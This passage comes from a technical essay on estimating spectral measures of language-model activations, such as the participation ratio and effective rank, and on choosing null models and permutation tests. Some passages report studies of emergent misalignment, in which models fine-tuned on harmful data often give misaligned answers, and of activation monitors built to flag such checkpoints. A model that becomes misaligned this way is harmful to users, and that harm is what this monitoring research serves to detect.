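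Prakash and Martin now use a count of outliers as their main signal. They shuffle all the entries of a weight matrix and look for eigenvalues far beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge. Shuffling preserves only the set of weight values, so a large outlier must come from a few extreme weights or from a nonzero average weight. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reports essentially no outliers before or during grokking in three kinds of network, and several once test accuracy declined. Some outliers were harmless, and removing others made the model worse. Prakash and Martin also found many outliers in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, but they do not treat this as proof of harmful overfitting and advise against using the count as a universal score for quality or safety.

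## Which estimators remove the bias, and what do they leave?

The small-sample bias of the PR comes from comparing rows with themselves. Chun and colleagues (ICLR 2026) built an estimator that leaves those comparisons out, which removes nearly all of the bias when the rows are independent. The entropy effective rank, RankMe and the threshold rank have no equally general correction.

### Comparing only distinct rows

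The PR is a ratio of two averages over pairs of rows. The numerator averages the product of the two rows' squared lengths, and the denominator averages their squared dot product. The naive estimate includes the n pairs that match a row with itself. If the true mean is zero, the corrected estimate is

$$\mathrm{PR}_{\text{row}} = \frac{\sum_{i\ne j}\|x_i\|^2\|x_j\|^2}{\sum_{i\ne j}(x_i\cdot x_j)^2} = \frac{\left(\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\right)^2-\sum_i\|x_i\|^4}{\sum_{i,j}(x_i\cdot x_j)^2-\sum_i\|x_i\|^4}$$

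The second form shows that the correction subtracts the sum of the fourth powers of the row lengths from both the numerator and the denominator of the naive ratio.

Suppose each row is a unit vector along one of three axes, with the axis and sign chosen at random, so the true PR is 3. Let a sample of three rows be (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The squared lengths sum to 3, so the naive numerator is 9. The squared dot products sum to 5: three from rows paired with themselves and two from the first two rows, counted in both orders. The naive PR is therefore 9/5, or 1.8. Subtracting 3 from the numerator and denominator gives 6/2, or 3, which equals the true PR.

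Other samples of three rows do less well.

| Axes in the sample | Probability | Naive PR | Corrected PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rows share an axis | 2/3 | 1.8 | 3 |
| All three differ | 2/9 | 3 | 6/0, undefined |
| All three agree | 1/9 | 1 | 1 |

The corrected denominator, divided by its six pairs, is 1/3, 0 and 1 in the three cases. Its probability-weighted average is 1/3, the true value. So the correction makes the numerator and denominator right on average, but their ratio can still be far off in a single small sample.

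### What centring adds

Real activations rarely have mean zero, and subtracting the sample mean puts a little of every row into every other row. The rows are then no longer independent, so the formula above is no longer exact. With 48 rows and a true PR of 200, it would give about 183.

Differences between rows avoid the problem, because the unknown mean cancels. Averaging over all sets of four distinct rows i, j, k and l gives

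$$\mathrm{PR}_{\text{row}} = \frac{\left\langle \|x_i-x_j\|^2\,\|x_k-x_l\|^2\right\rangle}{\left\langle \left((x_i-x_j)\cdot(x_k-x_l)\right)^2\right\rangle}$$

where the angle brackets denote the average. Chun and colleagues write the estimator as a longer combination of sums, which equals this one when multiplied out. Their form avoids looping over every set of four rows, and its cost grows with n and d at the same rate as the naive estimate's.

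The documentation for their software, PyPI's *Sample-size invariant measure of dimensionality*, requires at least four rows and warns against centring the data first. That warning matters for the zero-mean shortcut but shouldn't matter for the four-row formula, because subtracting the same vector from every row leaves the differences between rows unchanged. For language models, centring first can even help. If the mean is 100 times as long as a typical deviation from it, the separate sums are about 10 billion times larger than the denominator computed from them, and rounding error in single-precision arithmetic would make the result useless.

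To correct for recording only some of the neurons, the estimator also skips every product in which the same column appears twice. The software applies this correction by default, so anyone who has recorded a whole layer should select the row-only version. With 4,096 neurons of equal variance and a true PR of 200, the unneeded correction would raise the estimate only to 210. If a few neurons had most of the variance, so that the PR of the neurons' variances was 410 instead of 4,096, the correction would raise the estimate to about 390.

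### How the estimator performed

In the synthetic test, Chun and colleagues gave each input and each neuron a random vector with 50 coordinates. A neuron's response was the dot product of the two vectors plus noise of variance 0.2, so the true PR was 50. With 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the sampling law predicts a naive PR of about 29. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes, with a slight bias at the smallest ones. This is good evidence that the estimator corrects sampling bias, but only weak evidence that it handles noise, because the dot products have a variance of about 50 and noise therefore makes up only 0.4% of the total variance.

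They also tested the estimators on four sets of brain recordings from mice, macaques and humans. The true dimension of these recordings is unknown, so they checked whether small random subsets gave the same estimate as the full data. The estimate with both corrections changed least. The row-only version hardly depended on the number of images but did depend on the number of neurons, as expected when the neurons are a sample.

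The Llama 3 test is closest to how researchers use the PR on language models. The naive estimate from a tenth of the sentences was far too low, but it still showed the overall rise towards the middle layers and the fall after them. At a fixed n, the naive PR increases with the true PR, so the layers keep their order, but the differences between them shrink. With 48 rows, a rise in the true PR from 100 to 200 would appear as a rise in the naive PR from 32 to 39.

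### Equal n and extrapolation

Many researchers skip the correction and use the same number of rows for every model. This prevents spurious differences caused by unequal n, but real differences still appear smaller than they are.

The corrected PR restores the size of a real difference but doesn't make it easier to detect. If the rows have equal lengths, the corrected PR is a stretched version of the naive PR, so random errors grow along with real differences. For a true PR of 200 and 48 rows, a 1% random error in the naive value becomes a 5% error in the corrected one. Two models that were indistinguishable before the correction will probably remain so, and only more rows will separate them.

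The naive PR can also change at equal n when the true PR does not, because its bias depends on κ/n, where κ measures how unequal the row lengths are. Suppose fine-tuning makes some activation vectors longer, raising κ from 1 to 3, but leaves the true PR at 200. With 300 rows both times, the naive PR falls from 120 to 67. The corrected estimator accounts for unequal row lengths, so it does not systematically drop in this way.

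Using the same n for two models doesn't even guarantee that their estimated entropy effective ranks will be in the right order. The long-tailed spectrum with half its variance in one direction and half spread over 2,500 others has a true effective rank of 100, but 1,000 rows give an estimate of 57. A flat spectrum with 80 directions has a true effective rank of 80, and the same number of rows gives 77, so it would appear to have the higher rank.

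Researchers also plot a measure against n and judge by eye whether it has levelled off. If it hasn't, some extend the curve, which requires a formula for its shape. For example, suppose the naive PR is 67 at 100 rows and 120 at 300. The sampling law makes 1/PR a straight line in 1/n, and extending that line to infinite n gives the true value, 200. Treating the PR itself as a straight line in 1/n gives 147 from the same points. Other measures have no such simple law, so the choice of curve is mostly a guess.

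### Cancelling noise with two measurements

Leaving out self-comparisons doesn't remove noise from the signal, because noise changes the covariance matrix of the whole population. But a second measurement of the same inputs can cancel it, provided that the two have independent noise. For a language model, x_i might be the average activation for a word in one set of texts and y_i its average in another set. With mean zero, the noise-free estimate is

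$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\sum_{i\ne j}(x_i\cdot y_i)(x_j\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{i\ne j}(x_i\cdot y_j)(x_j\cdot y_i)}$$

Each input appears once through x and once through y in every product. Its noise in x is unrelated to its noise in y, so on average only the signal remains. In the earlier example where uniform noise raised the PR from 50 to 178, this estimator would bring it back to 50.

The order of the factors in the denominator affects the estimate. The formula Chun and colleagues print for two measurements squares x_i·y_j, which multiplies each row's noise by itself. If the sum also skips repeated columns, this adds no bias as long as the noise is independent across neurons. But the surrounding text shifts many neurons together, so the noise stays in the denominator. With all columns included, the printed formula would give 43 in the example above, turning an overestimate into an underestimate.

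Noise common to both measurements doesn't cancel. If a researcher draws both sets of prompts from one template, the template's effect on each word is the same in both and counts as signal. Chun and colleagues suggest averaging over many pairs of measurements when the noise is correlated, but this helps only if the shared noise differs from pair to pair, because averaging can't remove a component present in every measurement.

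The split-half comparison in *Through the Looking Glass*, which barely changed the measured PRs, also relies on two measurements. From each word's average activation in the two halves of the texts, it forms the cross-covariance matrix

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})^{\top}$$

It then averages M with its transpose and takes the PR of the result. In expectation, independent noise adds nothing to M.

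The bias from the limited number of words remains, because each word is still paired with itself when the method squares the matrix. The paper's other measurements use 512 candidates. If this calculation also used 512 words, and they stand for a larger vocabulary, correcting with the sampling law would raise a typical successful run from 103 to about 129 and the best failed run from 46 to about 50, widening the gap from 57 to 79. If the researcher cares only about those 512 words, there is no sampling bias to correct.

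### Shrinking the covariance matrix

Statisticians often stabilise a covariance matrix by shrinkage, which mixes the sample matrix with a simpler or better-known one. Mixing in a multiple of the identity matrix makes the eigenvalues more equal. This counteracts the spread that sampling creates, but it also raises the PR, just as uniform noise does.

Shrinkage is usually chosen by Ledoit and Wolf's criterion, which minimises the expected squared error of the whole matrix. This shrinks too much to estimate the PR accurately. For example, with a true PR of 50 in 1,024 dimensions and 100 rows, the naive PR is about 34. The best mixture by that criterion is 34% identity, and its PR is about 74. A mixture with 19% identity would give the correct PR, but choosing it requires knowing the true PR.

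Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, shrink towards a large reference sample instead. They wanted to control how evenly a language model spreads its variance during training, which meant measuring the spread on small batches. Their measure, IsoScore*, is a version of IsoScore that runs from 0 for a single direction to 1 for a perfectly round cloud. Working through its definition shows that IsoScore is the PR on another scale:

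$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{\mathrm{PR}-1}{d-1}$$

IsoScore therefore has the same small-sample bias. Rudman and Eickhoff tested it on a 768-dimensional Gaussian cloud whose true score was 0.86. By the sampling law, 700 points would give about 0.44. Mixing in the covariance of 75,000 separate points made the 700-point score much more accurate. In training, they computed this reference covariance from 250,000 token activations and updated it after every epoch (a full pass through the training data).

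This works well for a training penalty, but it can hide the change a researcher wants to measure. Suppose a model uses 200 directions equally before fine-tuning and only 100 of them afterwards. If the mixture gives 80% of the weight to a reference from before fine-tuning, the PR appears to fall from 200 to 192, although it has halved to 100. A new reference for each checkpoint would solve this, but the sample needed to estimate that reference is large enough to compute the PR directly.

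### Higher moments and the other measures

The idea of using only distinct rows extends beyond the PR. Chun, Chung and Lee (2024), in *Estimating the Spectral Moments of the Kernel Integral Operator from Finite Sample Matrices*, estimate sums of any whole-number power of the eigenvalues. For the sum of cubes, one averages a product around a triangle of three distinct rows:

$$(x_i\cdot x_j)(x_j\cdot x_k)(x_k\cdot x_i)$$

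An earlier method by Kong and Valiant does this for sampled rows with mean zero, and the 2024 method also handles sampled columns. Averaging over every cycle of rows soon becomes too slow, so both methods use only cycles whose rows appear in increasing order. This keeps the estimate unbiased but makes it noisier. Repeating the calculation with the rows reordered recovers some of the lost precision.

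These sums give corrected versions of the effective-number family for q = 2, 3, 4 and so on, but not of the entropy effective rank, which is the limit as q approaches 1. Entropy depends heavily on small eigenvalues that hardly affect the sums of higher powers. Reducing the tail of the long-tailed spectrum from 2,500 directions to 250 lowers the effective rank from 100 to 32, but changes the PR only from 3.998 to 3.984 and the sum of cubes even less. Recovering the entropy from these sums would require either extreme precision or an assumption about the shape of the tail.

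Another approach is to estimate the bias and subtract it. Gupta derives the leading term for the entropy effective rank, but the formula requires the true spectrum, and the sample gives only a distorted version of it. Gupta also notes that the bias is poorly understood when n is much smaller than d, as is usual with a few hundred prompts. The paper wrongly states that no invertible linear map changes the effective rank, when stretching a single axis can change it, so its mathematics needs checking before reuse.

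The jackknife does not need the true spectrum because it compares estimates from different sample sizes. If the bias is proportional to 1/n, halving the sample doubles it, so subtracting the half-sample estimate from twice the full-sample estimate cancels it. *Estimation of smooth functionals of covariance operators* (2022) develops the theory of this kind of correction for smooth functions of a covariance matrix. Entropy is harder to correct this way because −p ln p becomes infinitely steep as p approaches zero, and the values in a long tail are close to zero.

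The jackknife does well on a short spectrum and badly on a long one:

| True entropy effective rank of 100 | 500 rows | 1,000 rows | Jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal directions | 90 | 95 | 99.8 |
| One large direction, 2,500 small ones | 43 | 57 | 72 |

In the second case the bias isn't yet proportional to 1/n, because 1,000 rows can't span the tail. You can't tell from the two estimates how far the tail extends.

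A similar limit applies to the Vendi score, which measures a dataset's diversity as the exponential of the entropy of a similarity matrix's eigenvalues. If the similarities are dot products between rows of length 1, the score equals the uncentred entropy effective rank. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) proves that a sample size proportional to d is enough for convergence. With a similarity function that has infinitely many dimensions, the score was still rising after 20,000 images. The paper proposes using only the t largest eigenvalues, which reduces the required sample size to the order of t, but the truncated score converges to a different quantity. On the long-tailed spectrum, a cutoff of 100 would ignore most of the directions that give it an effective rank of 100.

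A corrected measure can also stop meeting its original definition. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), a study of how narrowly language models choose their citations, removes noise from the stable rank by subtracting from the diagonal of the matrix of dot products between rows. The corrected matrix can have negative eigenvalues, so the paper calls the result a "corrected spectral ratio" instead of a stable rank. It treats the corrected values as upper bounds and reports the uncorrected ones beside them. The PR can still be computed with negative eigenvalues because it uses only their sum and the sum of their squares, but the entropy effective rank can't because it uses their logarithms.

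For the entropy effective rank, RankMe and the threshold rank, the most reliable remedy is to collect more independent rows. If doubling n still changes the value noticeably, it is safer to describe the value as a property of both the model and the sample size, and to report the corrected PR with it.

### Errors that survive the correction

The corrected PR is still a ratio of two uncertain numbers, so some bias remains. Chun and colleagues show that this bias is small when every row overlaps the others to about the same degree. With several small samples, averaging the numerators and denominators separately and then dividing can reduce it further. Averaging the ratios instead would give too much influence to samples whose denominators happened to be close to zero.

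Rare extreme rows cause much larger errors. In the earlier case, 1% of rows are 30 times as long as the rest and all point the same way, so the true PR is about 1.2 although the ordinary rows have a PR of 200. A random sample of 100 rows contains at most one long row 74% of the time, and the corrected estimate is then about 200 because the sample has no pair of long rows to compare. With two or more long rows, the estimate drops to about 1.2. Although the correction makes both the numerator and denominator unbiased, most samples give an estimate more than 100 times too high, so row lengths are worth inspecting before applying any correction.

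The estimator also requires distinct rows to be independent, which tokens from the same text are not. For example, 20 texts of 500 tokens each, with a constant correlation of 0.3 between tokens in the same text, give 10,000 rows that are equivalent to only about 218 independent ones. If the true PR is 200, the naive PR is about 104, and removing only the comparisons of tokens with themselves raises it to 105. The same reasoning suggests comparing only tokens from different texts, or from four different texts in the centred formula. Prompts written from a shared template need the same treatment, with templates in place of texts.

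Bootstrapping the corrected estimator undoes the correction. A bootstrap sample often contains two copies of the same row, which the estimator treats as distinct rows. On average, comparing these copies adds back exactly the self-comparisons that the correction removed from the denominator. With 100 rows and a true PR of 200, the bootstrap values would centre on about 67, the original naive estimate.

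Drawing random halves of the data without replacement avoids the copies. The spread of the half-sample estimates is usually a fair approximation to the standard error of the full-sample estimate. For token data, each half should contain whole texts. The package's sweep over sample sizes also draws random subsets, but PyPI describes the error the sweep reports as the standard error of the mean across them. Drawing more subsets from the same prompts shrinks that error, so it doesn't measure how much the PR would change with new prompts.

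## What null model should a change in the spectrum be tested against?

With enough independent prompts, a corrected PR can establish that training changed a model's spectrum, but this is rarely informative. Training changes the weights and therefore the activations, so the null hypothesis of "no change" is implausible even before seeing the data. For example, Wang's harmless fine-tune lowered the entropy effective rank from 192 to 175. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) trained two small models on Wikipedia articles with the words in scrambled order. Even this meaningless text produced weight changes that were more concentrated in a few directions than those from instructions, code or ordinary articles.

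A useful null model includes everything that happened in training except the cause named in the claim. Different claims therefore need different nulls.

| Compare the change with | A larger change is not explained by |
|---|---|
| The same model on resampled prompts | The choice of prompts |
| Repeated runs of one recipe with new seeds | The luck of a single run |
| A matched benign fine-tune | Further training on similar data |
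| Inputs of the same format and length | Layout and length |
| Random directions or subspaces of equal size | What any direction would show |
| Unrelated concepts measured the same way | The measuring procedure |

None of these nulls can replace another. If the researcher ran each fine-tune only once, a change can exceed that of the benign fine-tune and still fall within the variation between seeds. The last two rows apply only to claims about particular directions, because the PR doesn't depend on where the directions point.

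Claims that nothing changed also need a null model. An earlier study found that post-training barely alters the effective rank of a model's weight matrices, and presented this as evidence that post-training is superficial. Altaf added random noise of the same size as the real post-training update to the weights of Qwen3-0.6B. The effective rank changed by only 0.5%, but accuracy on school maths problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. A small change in effective rank therefore can't show that an update was superficial.

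### Swapping the labels of two checkpoints

Suppose a researcher runs the same 200 unrelated prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning, and records the last token's activation each time. The corrected PR is 120 before and 112 after, so the difference D is −8.

To get a reference distribution, the researcher flips a coin for each prompt. On heads, the prompt's two rows trade places, so its "before" row goes into the "after" matrix and vice versa. On tails, they stay where they are. Each matrix still contains every prompt exactly once, so an unusual prompt can't end up on one side only. The researcher recomputes both PRs, notes their difference, and repeats the procedure B times. With D_b for the difference after the b-th round of swaps, the p-value is

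$$p = \frac{1+\#\{b : |D_b| \ge |D|\}}{B+1}$$

The extra 1 counts the original arrangement, which is one of the possible arrangements. If B is 999 and no swapped difference is as large as 8, p is 1/1,000. If the rows are tokens, the swaps should move whole texts, since tokens from the same text are not independent.

This small p-value is evidence only against the null hypothesis that the two checkpoints are interchangeable, which any fine-tune makes false. With 20,000 prompts, a drop from 120 to 119 could give the same p-value, and so could Wang's harmless fine-tune. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) applies a permutation test to the text that models write, under the null that two sets of outputs come from identical distributions. A small p-value there is likewise evidence that the distributions differ, but it doesn't show why.

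The swap test can reject even when the two PRs are truly equal. Suppose both checkpoints have a PR of 200, but training moved the average activation by twice the typical distance of a row from its own average. A swapped matrix then contains two separate clouds, and the direction between them accounts for half of the variance. Its PR is about 4, and two such matrices differ in PR by much less than 1, so an ordinary chance difference of 3 between the original PRs would look extreme. Centring each checkpoint's activations separately before swapping largely removes this problem, and scaling both checkpoints to the same average row length guards against a similar problem caused by differences in scale.

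### Ranking one run among harmless runs

To test whether harmful content caused the drop, the researcher needs other training runs. Suppose k matched benign fine-tunes start from the same model, and the claim is that harmful data lowers the PR more than benign data does. If the content makes no difference, the suspect run is equally likely to land at any of the k + 1 places in the ranking. The p-value is therefore

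$$p = \frac{1+\#\{\text{benign runs with a PR at least as low}\}}{k+1}$$

With k benign runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(k + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 runs. If the direction of the change wasn't chosen in advance, it takes at least 39, because the suspect run could have been extreme in either direction.

With three benign runs, as in Wang's experiment, a rank-based test can't give a p-value below 0.25. A suspect run with an effective rank of 150 would get 0.25 even though it would be more than 15 standard deviations below the benign average. A t-test that allows for the small sample would give about 0.006, but it assumes that runs follow a normal distribution, and three runs are too few to check that. With 19 benign runs, a suspect just below the lowest one gets the same p-value of 0.05 as a suspect far below it, so researchers should report the size of the gap alongside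 the p-value.

Repeating the suspect recipe, when possible, reduces the total number of runs needed. If the harmful and benign recipes have the same effect, the chance that three harmful runs all end lower than three benign ones is 1 in 20, so six runs can achieve what otherwise takes twenty. Harmful and benign runs can also be paired by seed. *Stoicheia* (2026), a paper on restoring ancient Greek texts, notes that the smallest two-sided p-value with n pairs is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six. An auditor who receives a single finished model can't use either method because they have only one suspect run.

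All of these calculations are valid only if the harmful and benign runs would be interchangeable if content had no effect. A suspect run with twice as many steps as the benign runs could rank last among any number of them because of the extra steps alone.

### The run as the unit of evidence

The 200 prompts in the swap test provide 200 observations of one pair of checkpoints but only one observation of the training method, because they all share the same random seed, data order and final weights. Adding prompts, layers or checkpoints makes the measurement of that run more precise but gives no information about how another run would turn out.

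Altaf's error bars come from resampling the layers of a model, and Altaf notes that they describe the spread over layers within one run, not the variation between runs. In one of the small models, the interval for the difference between two runs of the same instruction-tuning recipe just excluded zero, although the runs differed only in their seed and sample of data. Treating that interval as a test of the recipe would have produced a false positive.

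Treating checkpoints from the same run as independent can greatly overstate precision. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on 468 checkpoints from 36 fine-tuning runs. Their simplest version, a linear regression, missed 36 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, or 16.6%. If the checkpoints were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 12% to 22%. They resampled whole runs instead and got 6% to 30%, about the precision that 38 independent checkpoints would give.

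Some claims need a larger unit than even the run. Testing a claim about harmful data in general takes several harmful datasets, and testing one about language models takes several models. For example, the version of the monitor that did best on the four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model until Nghiem and colleagues recalibrated it.

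A study with only one run at the later stage can't separate the effect of the method from variation between runs. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public checkpoint that someone else had trained by reinforcement learning. The two models' directions separating reasoning questions from factual ones had an average cosine of only 0.45. Nabi rightly concludes that a direction found in one model may not carry over to the other. But without a second reinforcement-learning run or a comparison run of another kind, the rotation can't be attributed to reinforcement learning. Splitting the 400 questions in half and comparing the directions computed from each half within one model would show how much of the rotation is sampling error.

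### How close the match has to be

Fine-tuning on harmless data often produces most of the change seen after fine-tuning on harmful data. In a separate experiment, Nghiem and colleagues paired each dangerous answer to prompts about extreme sports with a harmless one. They trained four models on each set of answers with three seeds, for 24 runs in all. Along a set of directions chosen to track alignment, harmless training moved the activations 72% as far as dangerous training in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen. Only the dangerous runs produced models that often gave misaligned answers, but testing against a null of no change would have made the harmless runs look alarming too.

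In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports an even closer result for log-probabilities. Fine-tuning on bad data from four domains raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 units, and a matched benign mixture raised it by 115.2. About 90% of the increase was therefore not due to the data being bad. But when the models wrote their own answers, 26.9% were misaligned after the bad mixture, compared with 1.0% after the benign one.

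A control may also fail to be neutral. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of emergent misalignment, matches nearly every harmful dataset with a control that has the same prompts, domain and format. Almost all of the controls shifted behaviour by 0.090 or less on the benchmark's scale, but one model trained on secure code shifted by 0.275, more than the 0.233 reported for the harmful runs as a group. The paper suggests that training on code in general may have caused this shift. A researcher with only that control would have concluded that insecure code has no distinctive effect.

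The most closely matched null model is trained on the same text with only the preference signal removed. Altaf trained a model by DPO on 10,000 pairs of responses, then repeated the run with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in a random half of the pairs, so that the data contained no overall preference. On new pairs, the normal model favoured the preferred response 65% of the time and the control 51%, close to chance. But the stable rank of the weight change, as a fraction of its maximum, was nearly the same in both runs: 0.053 for the real preferences and 0.055 for the swapped ones, against 0.436 for random noise. The weight change does have a much lower rank than noise, but learning preferences didn't cause this. The result comes from one model that had learned its preferences only moderately well, so stronger training could still produce a difference.

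The length and format of the prompts used for measurement need the same attention. In Nabi's original comparison, prompt length alone could distinguish reasoning questions from factual ones with about 96.5% accuracy. Matching the lengths reduced this to 65%, but a classifier based on word frequencies still reached 96%, so other surface differences remained.

If length can't be matched, it can be measured separately. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, studied few-shot prompting, which places worked examples before a question. The examples make the prompt five to eight times longer, so they change the activations partly through length alone. Ovcharov replaced them with random text of the same length and compared both prompts with the bare question:

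$$\text{content shift} = \text{shift with examples} - \text{shift with random text}$$

Each shift is 1 minus the cosine between the activations with and without the added text. Random text accounted for between 11% and 79% of the total shift in the twelve models, and for more than 40% in only three of them. The share was highest in Llama 3.3 70B, the only model whose accuracy fell on both tasks when it was given examples. Its total shift was the fifth largest, but its content shift was the smallest of any transformer, so the total alone would have overstated how much the examples' content affected it.

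Across the ten models with usable answers, those with a larger content shift gained more accuracy from the examples, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.043). Ovcharov contrasts this with a correlation of 0.20 for the uncorrected shift, but the 0.20 is not a rank correlation. The rank correlation, computed from the same published figures, is about 0.42, so the control strengthens the pattern less than Ovcharov suggests. Without one influential model, the 0.65 also falls to 0.50. Random text is an imperfect control, as Ovcharov acknowledges, because it differs from real examples in grammar and predictability as well as in meaning. Examples with shuffled words or wrong labels would be closer controls.

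The same idea applies to spectral measures. If adding examples to a prompt raises the PR, the natural comparison is the change from adding random text of the same length. A chat template, the standard text wrapped around a user's message, needs a similar control.

### Random directions and shuffled dimensions

Some claims, such as "fine-tuning moved the model along its misalignment direction", are about a specific direction rather than the number of directions. The usual null is a random direction of equal length. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so this null is very easy to reject.

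Nadaf's study, for example, extracts a "persona" subspace in each of four domains by comparing activations when a prompt describes the speaker as reckless with activations when it describes the speaker as cautious. These subspaces overlap across domains 657 times as much as random subspaces would. But subspaces for writing style, extracted the same way, overlap even more (0.801, against 0.513 for persona), so sharing across domains is not specific to persona. A comparison with random subspaces alone would not have revealed this. Nadaf points out that a formal tone looks much the same in any domain, and shows that most of the shared persona subspace lies outside the style subspace.

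A comparison with directions for unrelated concepts can also support a claim. Nghiem and colleagues replaced their seven alignment-related directions with seven for concepts such as humour and formality. The share of dangerous checkpoints the monitor missed rose from 1.8% to 36.9%, not far from the 43.9% for random directions. The alignment-related directions evidently carry information that directions for other concepts lack.

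Shuffled data can give a more demanding null than random directions, and sometimes one that is too demanding. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) audited activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The direction was the average difference in activations between paired contrasting prompts. One null randomly flipped the sign of each difference before averaging.

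If all the differences lay along a single line, every shuffled average, after rescaling, would be the original direction or its exact opposite. The real differences were only partly aligned, but 25.3% of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. The original direction had a larger effect than all 320 random directions, but four shuffled directions had larger effects than the original, and each of those had a cosine above 0.8 with it. The shuffled test gave a p-value of 5/321, or 0.016, which was above the required 0.01. Luo and colleagues counted the test as failed because they had fixed the threshold in advance. But a larger effect from a near copy of the original direction is little evidence of whether the original is specific, so they recommend reporting the cosines between null directions and the original.

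Other shuffles don't change the statistic being tested. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, recorded activations while models worked out a hidden rule that reversed without warning. They sorted the activations into eight conditions and tested whether the direction that encodes the rule was parallel across conditions. Their null randomly reorders the activation dimensions, separately within each condition. This destroys any common direction across conditions but only relabels the axes within each one, so every condition keeps the same eigenvalues. The null is sensible for a claim about parallel directions, but it could never reject for a claim about the PR of a single condition, because the shuffled PR would always equal the observed one. A random rotation of all the activations, one of several nulls proposed in *The Dead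 Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), also preserves the eigenvalues, so it can't test the PR either.

Zeng and Wang also shuffled labels between sessions in which a model had inferred the new rule and sessions in which it had not. Shuffling the labels of whole sessions avoids treating every trial as independent. But the sessions came from 11 open models of very different sizes, and larger models inferred the rule more often, so the two groups also differ in model size, which may itself affect the geometry. Shuffling labels only among sessions of the same model would control for model size.

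### Testing many layers, measures and checkpoints

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" brain regions, because they had tested thousands of locations without correcting for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with a random, untrained language model. Several combinations of layer and principal component correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at p < 0.05, even though the model has learned nothing about sentiment.

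Spectral studies also risk false positives when they make many comparisons. Testing five measures on 28 layers at 10 checkpoints takes 1,400 comparisons, and about 70 would pass the 5% level by chance. Because neighbouring layers are similar, false positives tend to occur in several adjacent layers at once, which can look like a real effect.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Both need very small p-values, which small reference sets can't produce. SteerCheck's first screen used 100 random draws for each of three nulls, so no p-value could be below 1/101. Holm's correction tripled that minimum to 0.030, so the test could never have reached its threshold of 0.01. The full audit used 320 draws, which lowered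 the smallest possible corrected value to 3/321, or 0.0093.

When the null distribution comes from training runs instead of random draws, a Bonferroni correction over 28 layers is impractical because it would require 559 benign runs. Comparing each run's largest change avoids this. The researcher scales each layer's change by that layer's spread across all the runs, including the suspect one, then ranks the runs by their largest scaled change. Nineteen benign runs are again enough, because each had the same 28 chances to produce an extreme value. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses this approach to search over 32,000 learned features. The largest difference between two groups of texts was 31.55, while the largest after shuffling the labels averaged 1.43 over 200 shuffles.

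The null has to repeat every choice that depended on the data. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) looks for a direction that orders social roles from individuals to large institutions. Shuffling the roles' labels while keeping the direction fixed gave strong evidence for the order. The evidence was weaker when the researchers rebuilt the direction after each shuffle, because the direction was then fitted to the shuffled labels just as it had been to the real ones. Likewise, if a researcher picked layer 14 because it showed the largest drop, the null should use the largest drop across layers in each benign run.

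A null distribution also requires more than one shuffle. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) checked their results in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* against shuffled labels, an untrained model and shuffled layers, but ran each control with one fixed seed. By the formula above, a single draw can't give a p-value below 0.5. Nadaf's intervention experiments have a similar problem because they use the same random subspace as the control throughout.

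Fixing the measure, layer, tokens and direction before the decisive run removes most of these problems. Nadaf saved the persona subspace to disk before fine-tuning any model on bad data, and chose the main outcome in advance. Spreading bad data over four domains raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 units more than adding together four separately trained adapters. Subtracting the log-probability of aligned answers, an equally reasonable measure, changed the difference to −9.2. Both intervals excluded zero, so choosing the measure afterwards could have supported either conclusion.

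A test may fail to reject the null only because it is weak, so interpreting a negative result also requires checking that the test can detect a known effect. Luo and colleagues tried their test on a direction that makes a model continue in French, which they expected to have a clear effect, and the test detected the effect in both models they tried. For a spectral test, one could delete a known number of directions from a benign run's activations and find the smallest deletion that the test detects.

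## Do rank measures move in a reliable direction, and do they warn early?

Published results don't show that helpful training reliably moves a rank measure one way and damage moves it the other, so a developer can't judge a run by the sign of the change without training dozens of benign runs for comparison. Supervised fine-tuning raised the entropy effective rank in one study and lowered it in another, and in a controlled experiment the most damaged models had the highest rank. An alarm triggered by a change in either direction does detect damage, but it has rarely detected it earlier than held-out loss did.

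### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues measured public pretraining checkpoints of two model families, Pythia (160 million to 12 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 and 7 billion). At each checkpoint they computed the power-law exponent and the entropy effective rank from the last layer's activations at the last token of each text. Their main curves use 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens, and they estimate that the method needs about 10,000 texts.

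The effective rank went through three phases during training. While the learning rate was still ramping up, it dropped sharply and the models wrote repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again as variance concentrated in the leading directions. The loss fell almost steadily throughout, so the phases aren't visible in the loss curve alone. In OLMo 2 7B, the effective rank may have grown and shrunk once more late in training.

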